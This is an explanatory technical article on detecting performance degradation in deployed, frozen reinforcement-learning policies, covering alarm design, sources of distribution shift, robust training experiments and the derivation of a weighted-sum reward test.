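# Monitoring deployed reinforcement-learning policies for degradation without further online training

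## What is monitored and how an alarm works

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions, guided by a numerical score. Engineers have used it to train programs that play board games, steer stratospheric balloons and control fusion reactors. They usually switch off learning before deploying the program. Its environment keeps changing, so a program that passed its tests can perform worse a month later. A monitor is separate software that checks for this decline and raises an alarm when it detects one.

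### The policy and its rewards

A legged robot that carries parcels down a warehouse corridor can serve as an example. The *state* is the robot's situation at one moment, here its joint angles, speed and body tilt. The *action* is what it does next, here the torques it sends to its motors. The *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into probabilities over actions. After each action the robot is in a new state and receives a *reward*, a number for that single step. The reward might be the distance gained, minus a penalty for energy use and a large penalty for falling. An *episode* is one trip down the corridor, which ends when the robot arrives, falls or runs out of time. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Training adjusts the policy's parameters to raise the expected return, the average over many episodes.

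When a bearing in the right knee wears, the policy's parameters do not change and it sends the same torques in any given state, but the leg swings less far. The robot drifts, corrects, uses more energy and sometimes stumbles. This wear is a *shift*, a change in the process that produces states, observations, executed actions or rewards. A new floor or a faulty sensor would also be a shift. A fall in expected return caused by a shift is *degradation*. A shift does not always cause degradation, because the policy's ordinary corrections may fully compensate for a little wear.

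A *frozen policy* is one whose parameters no longer change in use, which makes the statistics much easier. Greenberg and Mannor (2021) point out in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that once the policy is fixed, the rewards are a random sequence, with no decisions left to model. A monitor can therefore treat the reward log like any other time series.

### Why operators freeze the policy

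In a plain-language post on that work, Greenberg describes the usual sequence for high-risk applications as train, freeze, test, and go to production. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this practice "train-then-fix" and trace it from the backgammon program TD-Gammon to AlphaGo and beyond. They explain that it worked so well for those projects because the environment was stationary or easy to simulate, or because the deployment was too short for drift to matter. None of these conditions holds for a warehouse robot that works for years.

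Operators still have good reasons to forbid learning during deployment. Learning requires exploration, which means trying actions whose results are hard to predict. Bad actions are harmless in a simulator but can be dangerous in deployment. Greenberg and Mannor give the example of an autonomous car that starts behaving strangely with a passenger inside, when beginning a round of training is not an option.

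Regulators tend to approve one fixed policy. In March 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limited its guidance on machine learning to models "frozen" at the time of approval and excluded online learning. That guidance did not cover reinforcement learning, but a proposed new issue, which EASA (2026) opened for comment in June, does. A frozen model's performance can still degrade after deployment. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they will detect and manage this degradation and data drift.

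American guidance for medical devices is more permissive. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) explains that a manufacturer generally needs a new submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the agency has already authorised a plan that describes the change. Such a plan can cover changes that software makes automatically, so a device may learn in use if its maker sets out beforehand what will change and how to test the result.

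Greenberg and Mannor write that training may take millions of episodes, but operators often need to detect a change within tens of episodes and a critical failure within less than one. If the parcel robot needs a minute per trip, a million episodes take nearly two years of continuous walking, while fifty take less than an hour.

Behdin and colleagues think that deploying a policy without further training is often a mistake. They argue that the best agents never stop learning in what they call measurable deployment, where a reward signal still arrives after release and the world is too complex for any finite training phase to cover. Cursor Tab, a code-completion system with over 400 million requests a day, collects users' reactions and updates its policy in cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours. It came to show 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Lyft's system for matching drivers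 to riders also learns in use, and brought in over $30 million in additional revenue a year. But a bad decision in either system leads to a dismissed suggestion or a longer wait for a car, while a robot that falls on somebody can injure them. Even with these lower stakes, Lyft ran extensive experiments before the global rollout.

A less drastic remedy is to train the policy under varied conditions, so that it tolerates changes without further learning. Greenberg and Mannor accept that such robust training may prevent degradation, but they argue for an external monitor because robust methods sometimes fail or run into conditions that break their assumptions. The monitor is therefore a backstop, and its usefulness depends on the quality of its alarms.

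### From reference data to an alarm

While the robot is known to work, its operator records many episodes, called the *reference data*. Greenberg suggests recording them during the test period before a product goes on sale. After deployment, the monitor runs a short routine repeatedly, perhaps several times per episode. It reduces the rewards from the most recent episodes (how many is the *lookback horizon*) to one number and compares that number with what the reference data would produce. If the number is too low, the monitor raises an alarm.

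Hypothesis testing provides a way to define "too low". The *null hypothesis* is that nothing has changed and recent episodes still come from the same process as the reference data. Even when this is true, the robot will occasionally have a run of poor trips by chance, and an alarm raised then is a *false alarm*. *Power* is the probability that the test detects a real degradation, and *detection delay* is the time between the change and the alarm.

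An example with invented numbers shows how these trade off. Suppose the healthy robot's return averages 100 points, with a standard deviation of 10 from trip to trip, and the worn knee lowers the average to 90. The monitor averages the trips in separate batches of four, which halves the standard deviation to 5, and alarms when a batch average falls below a threshold. If the returns are independent and follow a bell curve, the results are as follows. The last two columns are averages, and the delay is measured from a change at the start of a batch.

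| Trips per batch | Threshold | False-alarm probability per batch | Power per batch | Trips between false alarms | Detection delay in trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95 | 16% | 84% | 25 | 5 |
| 4 | 92.5 | 7% | 69% | 60 | 6 |
| 4 | 90 | 2% | 50% | 176 | 8 |
| 16 | 95 | 2% | 98% | 703 | 16 |

Lowering the threshold from 95 to 90 cuts false alarms by a factor of seven, but the monitor then misses the worn knee in half of all batches. Changing the threshold cannot reduce both kinds of error, because the bell curves of the healthy and the worn robot overlap. Batches of sixteen trips reduce both by making the curves narrower, but then the alarm cannot come before the sixteenth trip. Power also depends on how bad the wear is. If the drop is two points instead of ten, a threshold of 90 on four trips has a power of between 5 and 6%, not much higher than the false-alarm probability.

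Many robot monitors use a score that rises when something goes wrong, and they raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold on these monitors produces more alarms, both true and false, whereas it produces fewer on monitors that raise an alarm when the score falls below the threshold.

A monitor checks many batches in a week of work, so it has many chances to raise a false alarm. Operators care more about the whole week than about any one batch, so Greenberg and Mannor set the *false-alarm rate* per period of use. In their tests with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-dimensional running robot, they allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm per 50 episodes. At that rate, a monitor on a parcel robot that makes 200 trips a day would raise a false alarm about every five days.

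### Change, degradation and failure

A monitor can be built to detect any change, detect a fall in performance, or predict whether a particular run will fail. These tasks are easy to confuse, and a monitor built for one can give misleading results when used for another.

An *out-of-distribution detector* flags data unlike the reference data, whether or not performance has fallen, and it can do so quickly. *The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026) tested a measure of the coupling between an agent and its environment, computed from single steps, in 168 trials with deliberate perturbations. The measure had a median detection delay of 42 observation windows, against 184 for a monitor that used reward, because losses of reward must build up over episodes before they are noticeable. However, the earlier alarm is less informative because it doesn't show whether the policy is performing worse. New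 rubber on the parcel robot's feet could also trigger it, even though the robot might walk better than before.

Degradation is a fall in expected return, which is an average over many episodes. Even a monitor that uses rewards can respond to something other than such a fall. Greenberg and Mannor's tests give some steps of an episode much more weight than others. When the researchers shortened the pole of a simulated pendulum, the tests detected drops in reward at the heavily weighted steps, even in cases where the average reward had risen. They consider this an advantage because it can reveal a small change before it becomes harmful, but an operator interested only in performance would consider it a false alarm.

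Failure concerns a single episode while it is still going on. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) defines the task for vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A score $s(\tau_t)$ measures how far the run up to step $t$ departs from successful runs. The detection time is the first step at which the score exceeds a threshold $\delta$:

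$$T_\delta = \inf\{t \mid s(\tau_t) > \delta\}$$

If that never happens, the detection time is infinite. The aim is to tell failures from successes early in the run. The 2026 thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* does this without learning from recorded failures. It combines a check for inconsistent behaviour from moment to moment with a check on progress through the task.

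The difference between a failure monitor and a degradation monitor matters most for a policy that was never perfect. Suppose a robot arm has always dropped one part in ten. A failure monitor should alarm during each run in which the arm drops a part, but a degradation monitor should not alarm, because the drop rate has not changed. If the arm starts to drop two parts in ten, the degradation monitor should alarm, even though the next run will probably succeed.

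A shift can also degrade the failure monitor itself. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) freezes the robot policy but keeps training the monitor. On recorded robot runs, this monitor ranked failures better than a frozen one after unannounced switches of task or policy version, but somewhat worse on the first task, before any switch.

### What can follow an alarm

Greenberg and Mannor and Greenberg list most of the options:

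- A human takes over, such as the driver of a car or, for an automatic insulin device, a doctor.
- The system stops.
- Developers receive a record of what happened and look for the cause.
- Engineers retrain the policy away from the job. The new policy then needs new tests and new reference data.

Another controller can also take over as a *fallback*. In *Back on Track* (2026), the fallback makes a short corrective intervention, then returns control to the original policy.

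The number of false alarms an operator can tolerate depends on the response to each alarm. Sending a log file to the developers causes almost no disruption, halting a parcel robot delays it by some minutes, and halting a car in fast traffic may cause an accident. The response also has to suit the fault. A brief correction can save a single run in which a gripper holds a part badly, but a legged robot's worn knee will still be worn on the next run. The fallback controller uses the same knee, so its performance with that wear needs testing before anyone relies on it.

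### "Model-free" and "minimal assumptions"

"Model-free" here describes the monitor, whereas elsewhere in reinforcement learning it describes a learning algorithm that works without a model of the environment. The policy may have been trained with or without such a model. Greenberg and Mannor's monitor needs no knowledge of the process behind the rewards or of the policy, whose parameters and architecture can stay secret. It works without observing the states, and the process need not be Markov, which means that the next state may depend on more than the current state and action. Within an episode, rewards may depend on one another and may vary more at some steps than at others. Greenberg and Mannor contrast this with a change detector by Banerjee and colleagues (2016), which requires a Markov process, full observation of the states and a known transition model.

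Other recent systems meet only part of this definition. *Progress Probes $P^2$* uses activations from inside the policy. *Back on Track* treats the policy as a black box but learns a model of how the robot and its surroundings move.

The monitor depends on two minimal assumptions. The first is that the policy is the same one that produced the reference data. After a software update to the gait, the monitor would be comparing two different policies. The second is that the reference data show the robot working properly. If the operator recorded them when the knee was already worn, later data would be compared against a limp.

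Episodes also have to be comparable. Greenberg assumes that they are independent and identically distributed, meaning that each is a fresh draw from the same process. This is probably the hardest condition to meet outside a simulator. A battery that runs down over the day makes consecutive trips resemble each other, and a week of heavy parcels can lower a robot's returns even when the robot is working properly.

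Monitoring also requires a signal to observe. A simulator computes the reward at every step, but in the warehouse somebody has to measure distance, energy and falls. Ride-sharing platforms already track completed rides, as Behdin and colleagues note, and this stream of rewards also makes continued learning possible there. Greenberg and Mannor observe that their test works on any episodic signal, so where no reward is available it could monitor motor current, for example. An alarm would then show that the current had changed, and somebody would still have to check whether the robot was walking worse.

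## Experiments on how fixed policies lose performance

A worn knee changes how far the parcel robot's leg swings for a given torque. Even this small change can greatly reduce the return, because each action determines the state in which the policy must choose the next one.

### From one change to a lower return

The policy sends its usual torque, but the robot's leg swings short and its body ends the step tilted further forward than usual. Such tilts were rare in training, so the policy's torques are poorly tuned for them and the next torque is a worse choice. The body tilts further still, into states that never occurred in training, where the policy's output may be close to arbitrary. Each step earns less reward because the robot covers less distance and uses more energy, and a fall ends the episode with a large penalty. This cycle can also stop if the robot stumbled often in training and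 the policy learned to recover from a forward tilt.

Performance can also fall in familiar states. Behdin and colleagues show this with the Rusting Pendulum, a simulated rod that a policy has to swing upright. Over a time step of length $h$, its angular velocity $\omega$ changes by

$$\omega_{t+1} - \omega_t = h\,\left(G_t + c\,A_t - b_t\,\omega_t\right)$$

where $G_t$ is the effect of gravity at the rod's current angle, $A_t$ is the torque the policy applies, and $c$ is a constant that depends on the rod's mass and length. The last term in the brackets is the rust, which slows the rod in proportion to its speed, and $b_t$ grows roughly with the square of time. The researchers let one agent learn for 250,000 steps, copied its policy every 30,000 steps, and ran each copy with learning switched off. On an ordinary pendulum the later copies did as well as the learner. On the rusting one, a copy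 from a low-friction period had never learned the larger torques that the rod now needed, and its performance fell. The same trend appeared across 30 runs.

The policy observes the rod's position and speed but not the joint's friction. At the same position and speed, a rusty joint needs more torque than a clean one, so no fixed rule based only on these observations can be ideal for both.

### Five places where a shift can enter

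Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, sort shifts by the part of the process that changed. They write the probability of a single step, with state $s$, observation $o$, action $a$, next state $s'$ and reward $r$, as a product of five factors:

$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\,p(o\mid s)\,p(a\mid s,o)\,p(s'\mid s,a)\,p(r\mid s,a,s')$$

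The first factor is a separate source only at the start of an episode, because each later state follows from the step before. For each source, the table gives an example for the parcel robot and the change the researchers made in a small test world.

| Source of shift | Factor | Parcel robot | Change in the test world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial states | $p(s_0)$ | Trips start from a new loading bay | The agent starts on the right side, not at the bottom |
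| Observations | $p(o\mid s)$ | The tilt sensor reads two degrees too high | The agent's view shifts by one cell in both directions |
| Policy implementation | $p(a\mid s,o)$ | A new chip computes with fewer digits | The agent picks actions from rounded values |
| Dynamics | $p(s'\mid s,a)$ | The knee wears | Obstacles move one cell per step |
| Rewards | $p(r\mid s,a,s')$ | The operator raises the energy penalty | Penalties and prizes change size |

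A frozen policy can behave differently if the hardware that runs it changes. Wibowo and colleagues class a motor that distorts the policy's commands as a change in dynamics, because $a$ stands for the action the policy chose. Other researchers treat such distortion as a separate source of change.

Changes in reward are a special case. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *RobustRLlib* that such changes cannot alter the actions of a frozen policy. If the operator raises the energy penalty, the parcel robot walks exactly as before, but its return falls. A monitor that tracks rewards would raise an alarm, and an engineer who then inspected the knee would find nothing wrong.

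The source of a change can also be hard to find from the data. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts on the left 70% of the time. If it later starts on the left only 30% of the time, but its camera also begins to mirror the image, the first observation is still "left" in 70% of episodes. The two changes may show only once the agent moves.

The test world is a grid of 30 by 30 cells with ten obstacles and one goal, and the agent sees only the cells around it. The researchers trained agents with three standard algorithms. DQN learns the value of each action from stored experience, while A2C and PPO adjust the policy directly from fresh experience. After 250 episodes, the researchers changed one component and continued for another 150. The table shows the average percentage success rate after the change, with the lowest point in brackets. Each figure is an average over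 five runs.

| Source of shift | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any shift | 96 | 81 | 73 |
| Initial states | 55 (29) | 72 (58) | 59 (33) |
| Observations | 44 (17) | 56 (33) | 76 (54) |
| Policy implementation | 87 (72) | 82 (76) | 81 (75) |
| Dynamics | 80 (66) | 59 (41) | 46 (29) |
| Rewards | 75 (46) | 63 (53) | 68 (50) |

The performance loss depended on both the algorithm and the source of the shift. Moving obstacles hurt PPO most. DQN performed fairly well with them but lost more than half its success when its view shifted. Some of the PPO figures rise after the shift because PPO was still improving, but every agent that experienced a shift did worse overall than the same kind of agent without one.

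All these agents kept learning after the change, so the figures combine the initial loss of performance with any later recovery. The new rewards could affect behaviour only through this learning. The results also do not show how much the shift reduced performance at first, because Wibowo and colleagues measure success over the preceding 50 episodes, and one failed episode can lower that rate by at most two percentage points. Results varied widely between runs.

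Tests that switch learning off before the shift better reflect how a frozen policy behaves. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) built *Robust Gymnasium*, a benchmark of over sixty tasks that let researchers disturb observations, actions or the environment. They used PPO to train a policy for HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, without disturbance, then added random noise. According to figures listed by Wibowo and colleagues, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduced the return from 5,751 to 901 (84%) when added to observations and to 3,790 (34%) when added to actions. The same amount of noise may not disturb observations and actions equally, so the comparison doesn't prove that observation faults are worse in general.

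Wibowo and colleagues also reanalysed RL-ViGen, a benchmark that tests policies on altered images. A policy for a simulated robot hand, trained with the VRL3 method, succeeded about 90% of the time in its original scene. It never succeeded after a mild change of colours, but succeeded 61% of the time after a mild change of camera position. The success rate of a policy trained with another method, PIE-G, fell from about 86% to 60% under severe colour changes and to 16% under a severe camera change. One driving policy scored slightly higher in mildly altered weather than in training, so that shift did not degrade its performance. The training figures are approximate because the researchers read them off published graphs.

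### How robust training works

Robust training tries to stop the loop in advance by preparing the policy for changed conditions. One approach is worst-case optimisation, which Chen and colleagues write as

$$\max_{\pi}\;\inf_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;J(\pi;P,r_0)$$

Here $J$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ when the dynamics are $P$ and the reward function is the original $r_0$. The designer chooses the *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{P}$ of dynamics the robot might face. The inner part of the formula finds the dynamics in $\mathcal{P}$ under which the policy does worst, and the outer part selects the policy with the highest worst-case return. This protects the robot only if the real dynamics belong to $\mathcal{P}$, and it does not protect against changes in the rewards, which stay fixed in the formula.

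*Domain randomisation* draws physical parameters such as friction and mass from fixed ranges at the start of each training episode, so the policy learns to do well on average over those ranges. The method depends on the designer choosing wide enough ranges, and on the simulator having a parameter for whatever will change. Chen and colleagues used it to train a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with friction coefficients between 0.2 and 1.1 and control delays of 20 to 60 milliseconds. They then tested at a friction coefficient of 0.1 and a delay of 80 milliseconds, both outside the training ranges. A wet floor or a busy processor could plausibly push a real robot outside its training ranges too.

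Adversarial training adds a second learner, the adversary, which is rewarded for reducing the policy's reward. In some versions the adversary pushes the robot, and in others it alters the observations, in both cases up to a set limit. The policy and the adversary learn in turns, so training concentrates on the policy's current weaknesses. The method assumes that real disturbances resemble the adversary's and stay within its limits. For example, a policy trained only against pushes has not been trained to handle a miscalibrated sensor.

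Domain randomisation and worst-case optimisation can favour different policies. In an invented example, the parcel robot can use a fast gait, which earns 100 points with a healthy knee and 60 with a worn one, or a careful gait, which earns 75 and 70. If half the training episodes have a worn knee, domain randomisation favours the fast gait, which averages 80 points against 72.5 for the careful gait. Worst-case optimisation favours the careful gait, because its minimum is 70 points against 60 for the fast gait. Neither calculation accounts for an overheating motor, because the designer didn't include one.

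### Robust policies under stronger and unfamiliar shifts

Gu and colleagues found weaknesses in both robust and standard methods. OMPO, a method designed for changing dynamics, lost a significant part of its performance on a simulated four-legged robot when gravity and wind varied, even though these disturbances were also present during training. The standard algorithms lost performance fastest when the disturbance had been absent from training.

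Chen and colleagues tested policies after freezing them, which is closer to a monitor's situation. They compared 14 robust algorithms with six standard ones under 220 altered conditions, grouped into four levels of severity. For the simulated walking and running robots, the mildest level changed gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10% and the most severe by 40%. A score of 0 is roughly what a random policy gets, and 100 is what a strong reference policy gets.

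Robust training is worth using, since robust methods did better on average at every level. But the scores of both groups fell as severity increased, and the robust methods' lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the most severe, where help is most needed.

The shift a method was designed for did not reliably predict its strengths. In the tests of individual shifts on a one-legged hopping robot, a policy trained against falsified observations ranked first among the online methods for disturbed observations, as expected, and also for disturbed actions. An engineer therefore can't choose a robust method from its description alone and assume it covers the matching fault.

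Real faults may also occur together. The researchers applied combinations of faults from earlier robotics projects to the hopping robot and to an arm that pushes objects. The hopping robot faced altered friction, mass and motor strength, occasional shoves, noisy torques and late commands all at once. The strongest online and offline robust methods both scored less than half of what they scored without disturbances. Late commands alone cut the hopping robot's score by about two-thirds, because a balancing robot that reacts late falls over.

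Chen and colleagues also tested robots opening a drawer under physical conditions outside their training ranges. A policy trained with domain randomisation matched the 99.6% score of a policy trained with a safety method, but it exceeded its joint-strain limit in every episode, while the other policy stayed within the limit in 84% of episodes. A monitor that reads only the reward will not detect joint strain if the reward ignores it.

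The second result comes from a vision-language-action model that fits a battery into a computer mouse. Blurring its camera images changed them by only 13% but cut performance to a third, while a change in brightness altered the same images seven times as much and barely affected performance. The size of an input change is therefore a poor predictor of lost performance, which is a problem for out-of-distribution detectors. Performance here meant how closely the arms followed a recorded demonstration, so it may not match the task completion rate.

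### A small sensor error that stopped a robot

In *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift*, Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested controllers on the ant, a simulated four-legged robot. They added 0.1 to the sensor reading for the angle between the torso and the front left leg. A hard knock could leave a real joint sensor with a similar constant error. With learning switched off, none of the controllers could move the ant.

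Each controller was an ensemble, a group of neural networks that choose an action together. In two of the three versions, the designers had hidden a random part of the observations from each network, so some networks didn't use the faulty reading. This resembles robust training, since the networks learn to work with missing sensors, but that alone didn't restore movement.

The ant recovered when the researchers let the networks keep learning. Every network proposes an action with a variance, which is low when it is confident. The ensemble combines the proposals one after another:

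$$\bar\mu_n = \bar\mu_{n-1} + k_n(\mu_n - \bar\mu_{n-1}), \qquad k_n = \frac{\bar\sigma_{n-1}^2}{\bar\sigma_{n-1}^2 + \sigma_n^2}$$

Here $\mu_n$ and $\sigma_n^2$ are the proposal and variance of network $n$, and the barred symbols are the combined values so far. A confident network has a small $\sigma_n^2$, so $k_n$ is near 1 and the combined action moves most of the way to its proposal. After each step, the ensemble trains its members towards the combined action, without using reward. Over 100 episodes, the ensembles whose networks received 50% or 70% of the readings came close to their original performance. The ensemble whose networks received all the readings did not recover, presumably because the false reading affected every network.

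Lemmel and colleagues also tested a simulated cheetah under slowly rising sensor noise. With learning on, it ran significantly further before collapsing. When they set one of the ant's sensors to zero, it recovered only partially. They have not tried the method on a physical robot or with several faulty sensors at once.

The controllers learned by imitating 50 recorded runs of a competent PPO policy rather than by trial and error. Those recordings probably contain few stumbles, so the controllers may be more fragile than most policies trained by reinforcement learning. The experiment still shows that one slightly wrong number can disable a working controller.

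### The argument for a backstop

Greenberg and Mannor argued for an external monitor because robust training can fail or its assumptions may not hold, and the experiments support both reasons. Robust policies lost performance even under the kinds of disturbance they had trained with, and lost more when faults were severe or combined. Nobody can check before deployment that every future fault lies inside the uncertainty set.

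A monitor can help because it depends on different assumptions from the robust policy. It needs trustworthy reference data and a signal that reflects performance, but the designer doesn't have to list the possible faults beforehand. If the designer forgot about overheating motors, the robust policy may fail when one overheats, but the monitor can still detect that the parcel robot is arriving late. The policy and monitor can also fail together, since a broken tilt sensor could mislead the policy and corrupt a reward calculated from the same sensor.

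The monitor does not improve the policy, and it needs evidence of degradation before it can raise an alarm. If a knee wears slowly, the alarm may come while the robot is still useful. A fault like the ant's destroys performance at once, so the alarm can only limit how long the robot lies in the corridor. Robust training and monitoring therefore complement each other, and an operator who can do both has good reason to.

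### The case against freezing

Behdin and colleagues see little justification for freezing a policy while a trustworthy reward is still available. They argue that a limited agent can stop learning once it finds a problem's solution, which is possible in some cases, such as checkers, which a program has solved completely. In most real deployments, however, no policy the agent can reach is best in every situation, and conditions keep changing, partly because of the agent's own actions. For instance, a recommendation system changes its users' tastes, so a policy that suited their old tastes no longer fits.

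They also argue that exhaustive testing does not make a frozen policy safer, because the tests reflect only conditions at the time of testing. A policy that was safe then can later become unsafe or need human intervention, which carries its own risks. Periodic retraining produces a sawtooth pattern, in which performance falls until somebody notices, jumps after retraining and then falls again. On the Rusting Pendulum, the agent that kept learning stayed close to the best possible performance throughout.

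This argument is strong for systems where mistakes do little harm and feedback is plentiful, but weaker elsewhere, partly for reasons that Behdin and colleagues accept. They note that a robot vacuum cleaner gets rich feedback in an instrumented factory but only sporadic feedback in a home. A worn sensor can also corrupt the signal from which the agent learns. In fields such as aviation, regulators may not accept a policy that changes after approval.

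Learning also takes time, and the agent performs badly in the meantime. In the grid experiments of Wibowo and colleagues, the DQN agent's success rate fell to 17% after its view shifted, even though it kept learning, and was only 61% after 150 episodes. The PPO agent ended at 40% after the obstacles began to move. A delivery company could hardly accept 150 such trips from a robot that works among people. The Rusting Pendulum compares a learner only with policies that are never retrained. It doesn't test a frozen policy with a monitor that prompts early retraining, which would reduce how far performance drops before each retraining.

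An agent that keeps learning also needs monitoring. Behdin and colleagues advise operators to monitor performance, data drift and safety limits, and to keep a fallback policy ready in case the learner behaves unexpectedly. The self-repairing ensemble, for example, trains its members towards whatever the confident ones agree on, so if a fault made most of them confidently wrong, learning would spread the error.

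A policy that keeps learning is harder to monitor than a frozen one. Its rewards change whenever it updates, so old reference data no longer apply, and a drop in return could come from a change in the environment or from a bad update. One compromise is to freeze the policy, let the monitor determine when to retrain it, and have people test each new policy before deployment. Behdin and colleagues count retraining as continual learning if the system itself determines when to start.

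## Proofs about the best test for falling rewards

A monitor that uses rewards has to reduce several episodes to one number, and the average reward is often a poor choice. Greenberg and Mannor proved that, under certain conditions, a weighted sum of the rewards has more power than any other test with the same false-alarm probability. The monitor calculates the weights from the reference data. But if a fault doesn't fit the conditions, a test with these weights can miss a large loss of reward.

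### Why ordinary tests fail within an episode

Many standard tests for a falling average assume that measurements are independent and identically distributed. One is CUSUM, a method from factory quality control that adds up small shortfalls until the total crosses a limit. Rewards within an episode usually violate both assumptions. The parcel robot earns less while accelerating from a standstill than at full speed, so a test that assumes a constant mean would find a drop at the start of every trip. The rewards are also not independent, because a stumble lowers several in a row.

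This correlation makes averages noisier than they seem. If $n$ rewards each have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

If each pair of 100 rewards has a correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation of their average is 3.3 times what it would be if they were independent. A test that assumes independence and aims for a 5% false-alarm probability would raise false alarms 31% of the time.

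Real reward logs are more complicated than this. Greenberg and Mannor recorded 10,000 episodes of HalfCheetah, each 1,000 steps long. The variance of the rewards never stabilized within an episode, and correlations lasted for hundreds of steps. The correlation between two rewards depended both on the time between them and on when in the episode they occurred.

A common way around the problem is to treat each episode's return as a single measurement. Returns from separate episodes can be independent even when the rewards within them are not. But the monitor then has to wait for an episode to end, and it can't account for some parts of an episode being much noisier than others.

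### The covariance matrix and the episodic signal

The *covariance* of two rewards measures how much they vary together. It is the average product of their deviations from their means. For an episode of $T$ steps, the covariance matrix $\Sigma_0$ is the $T \times T$ table of covariances between the rewards at each pair of steps. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the rewards at individual steps.

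Greenberg and Mannor define an *episodic signal* as a series of rewards whose episodes are independent and follow the same joint distribution $f_0$. For $K$ complete episodes, the probability density of the whole series is a product with one factor per episode:

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_{KT})=\prod_{k=0}^{K-1} f_0(x_{kT+1},\dots,x_{kT+T})$$

Under $f_0$, the steps within an episode can depend on each other in any way, and each can have its own mean and variance. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the whole series has copies of $\Sigma_0$ along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the latest episode is unfinished, the last copy includes only the steps so far, so the monitor can run a test in the middle of an episode.

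The definition can also fit a machine that runs continuously without resetting, if other machines of the same kind supply the reference data. It extends to several signals at once too. An engineer could record motor current alongside the reward and treat the two as one longer episode, though the matrix would then have four times as many entries to estimate.

Estimating the matrix is difficult even with rewards alone, because a matrix for 1,000 steps has 500,500 distinct entries. Greenberg and Mannor averaged the HalfCheetah rewards over blocks of 25 steps, which left 40 blocks and 820 distinct entries. They found that 300 reference episodes were enough to set the false-alarm rate reliably, and that 3,000 gave almost the same results as 10,000.

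### From the likelihood ratio to a weighted sum

Suppose the rewards follow a multivariate normal distribution, the bell curve for many variables, with mean vector $\mu$ in healthy operation and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. *Uniform degradation* lowers every mean by the same amount $\varepsilon$ and leaves $\Sigma$ unchanged.

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability density of the observed rewards after such a drop, divided by their density in healthy operation. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result from 1933, the most powerful test with a given false-alarm probability is the one that alarms when this ratio is too high. For normal rewards, with $\mathbf 1$ standing for a vector of ones, the logarithm of the ratio is

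$$\tfrac12 (X-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(X-\mu)-\tfrac12 (X-\mu+\varepsilon\mathbf 1)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(X-\mu+\varepsilon\mathbf 1)$$

Multiplying out the second term cancels the first, which leaves

$$-\varepsilon\,\mathbf 1^\top\Sigma^{-1}(X-\mu)-\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\,\mathbf 1^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1$$

The observed rewards $X$ now appear in only one place, multiplied by the weights

$$W=\mathbf 1^\top\Sigma^{-1}$$

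Everything else in the ratio is constant, so the ratio is high exactly when the weighted sum $W\cdot X$ is low. The weight of each step is the sum of its row in the inverse covariance matrix. The best test raises an alarm when $W\cdot X$ falls below a threshold. Greenberg and Mannor call this the *uniform degradation test*.

The lemma compares two fully specified distributions, which requires fixing the drop size $\varepsilon$. The size of a future drop is unknown, but $W$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$, so the same test is the most powerful for every size of drop.

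The result depends on rewards being normally distributed, their covariance staying the same and their mean dropping equally at every step. A worn knee could easily break all of these conditions, for example by making the robot's rewards more variable as well as lower. When Greenberg and Mannor changed HalfCheetah's gravity, mass and penalty for energy use, some changes lowered the rewards fairly evenly, while others lowered them mainly in certain parts of the episode. A fault that breaks the conditions reduces the test's power but does not cause more false alarms, because the threshold depends only on how the statistic behaves in the healthy reference data.

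Physicists use the same weights to combine measurements. Lista (2016), in *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method*, describes how to merge several uncertain measurements of one quantity into the best linear unbiased estimate, which is the weighted average with the smallest variance among those that are correct on average. In a monitor, each step's shortfall from its usual mean is one measurement of the common drop $\varepsilon$. The weights minimize variance even if the measurements aren't normally distributed, which helps to explain why they remain useful in that case.

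### How much the weights can gain

Take an invented task with two independent steps per episode. The first is quiet, with variance 1, and the second is noisy, with variance 100:

$$\Sigma_0=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&100\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_0=(1,\;0.01)$$

The weighted test therefore gives the less noisy first step 100 times as much weight as the second. The plain average weights both steps equally, so noise from the second step obscures the evidence from the first.

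Greenberg and Mannor compared the two tests without assuming normal rewards. They let the number of episodes $K$ grow, so that the central limit theorem makes both statistics approximately normal. With a fixed drop, both tests would eventually detect it every time, which would make the comparison useless. They therefore let the drop shrink as the data grow, to $\varepsilon/\sqrt K$ per step. In the limit, the power of each test is

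$$\text{plain average: }\ \Phi\!\left(q_\alpha+\frac{\varepsilon T}{\sqrt{\mathbf 1^\top\Sigma_0\mathbf 1}}\right)\qquad \text{weighted: }\ \Phi\!\left(q_\alpha+\varepsilon\sqrt{\mathbf 1^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}\mathbf 1}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$, and $q_\alpha$ is the value it falls below with probability $\alpha$, about −1.645 when $\alpha$ is 5%.

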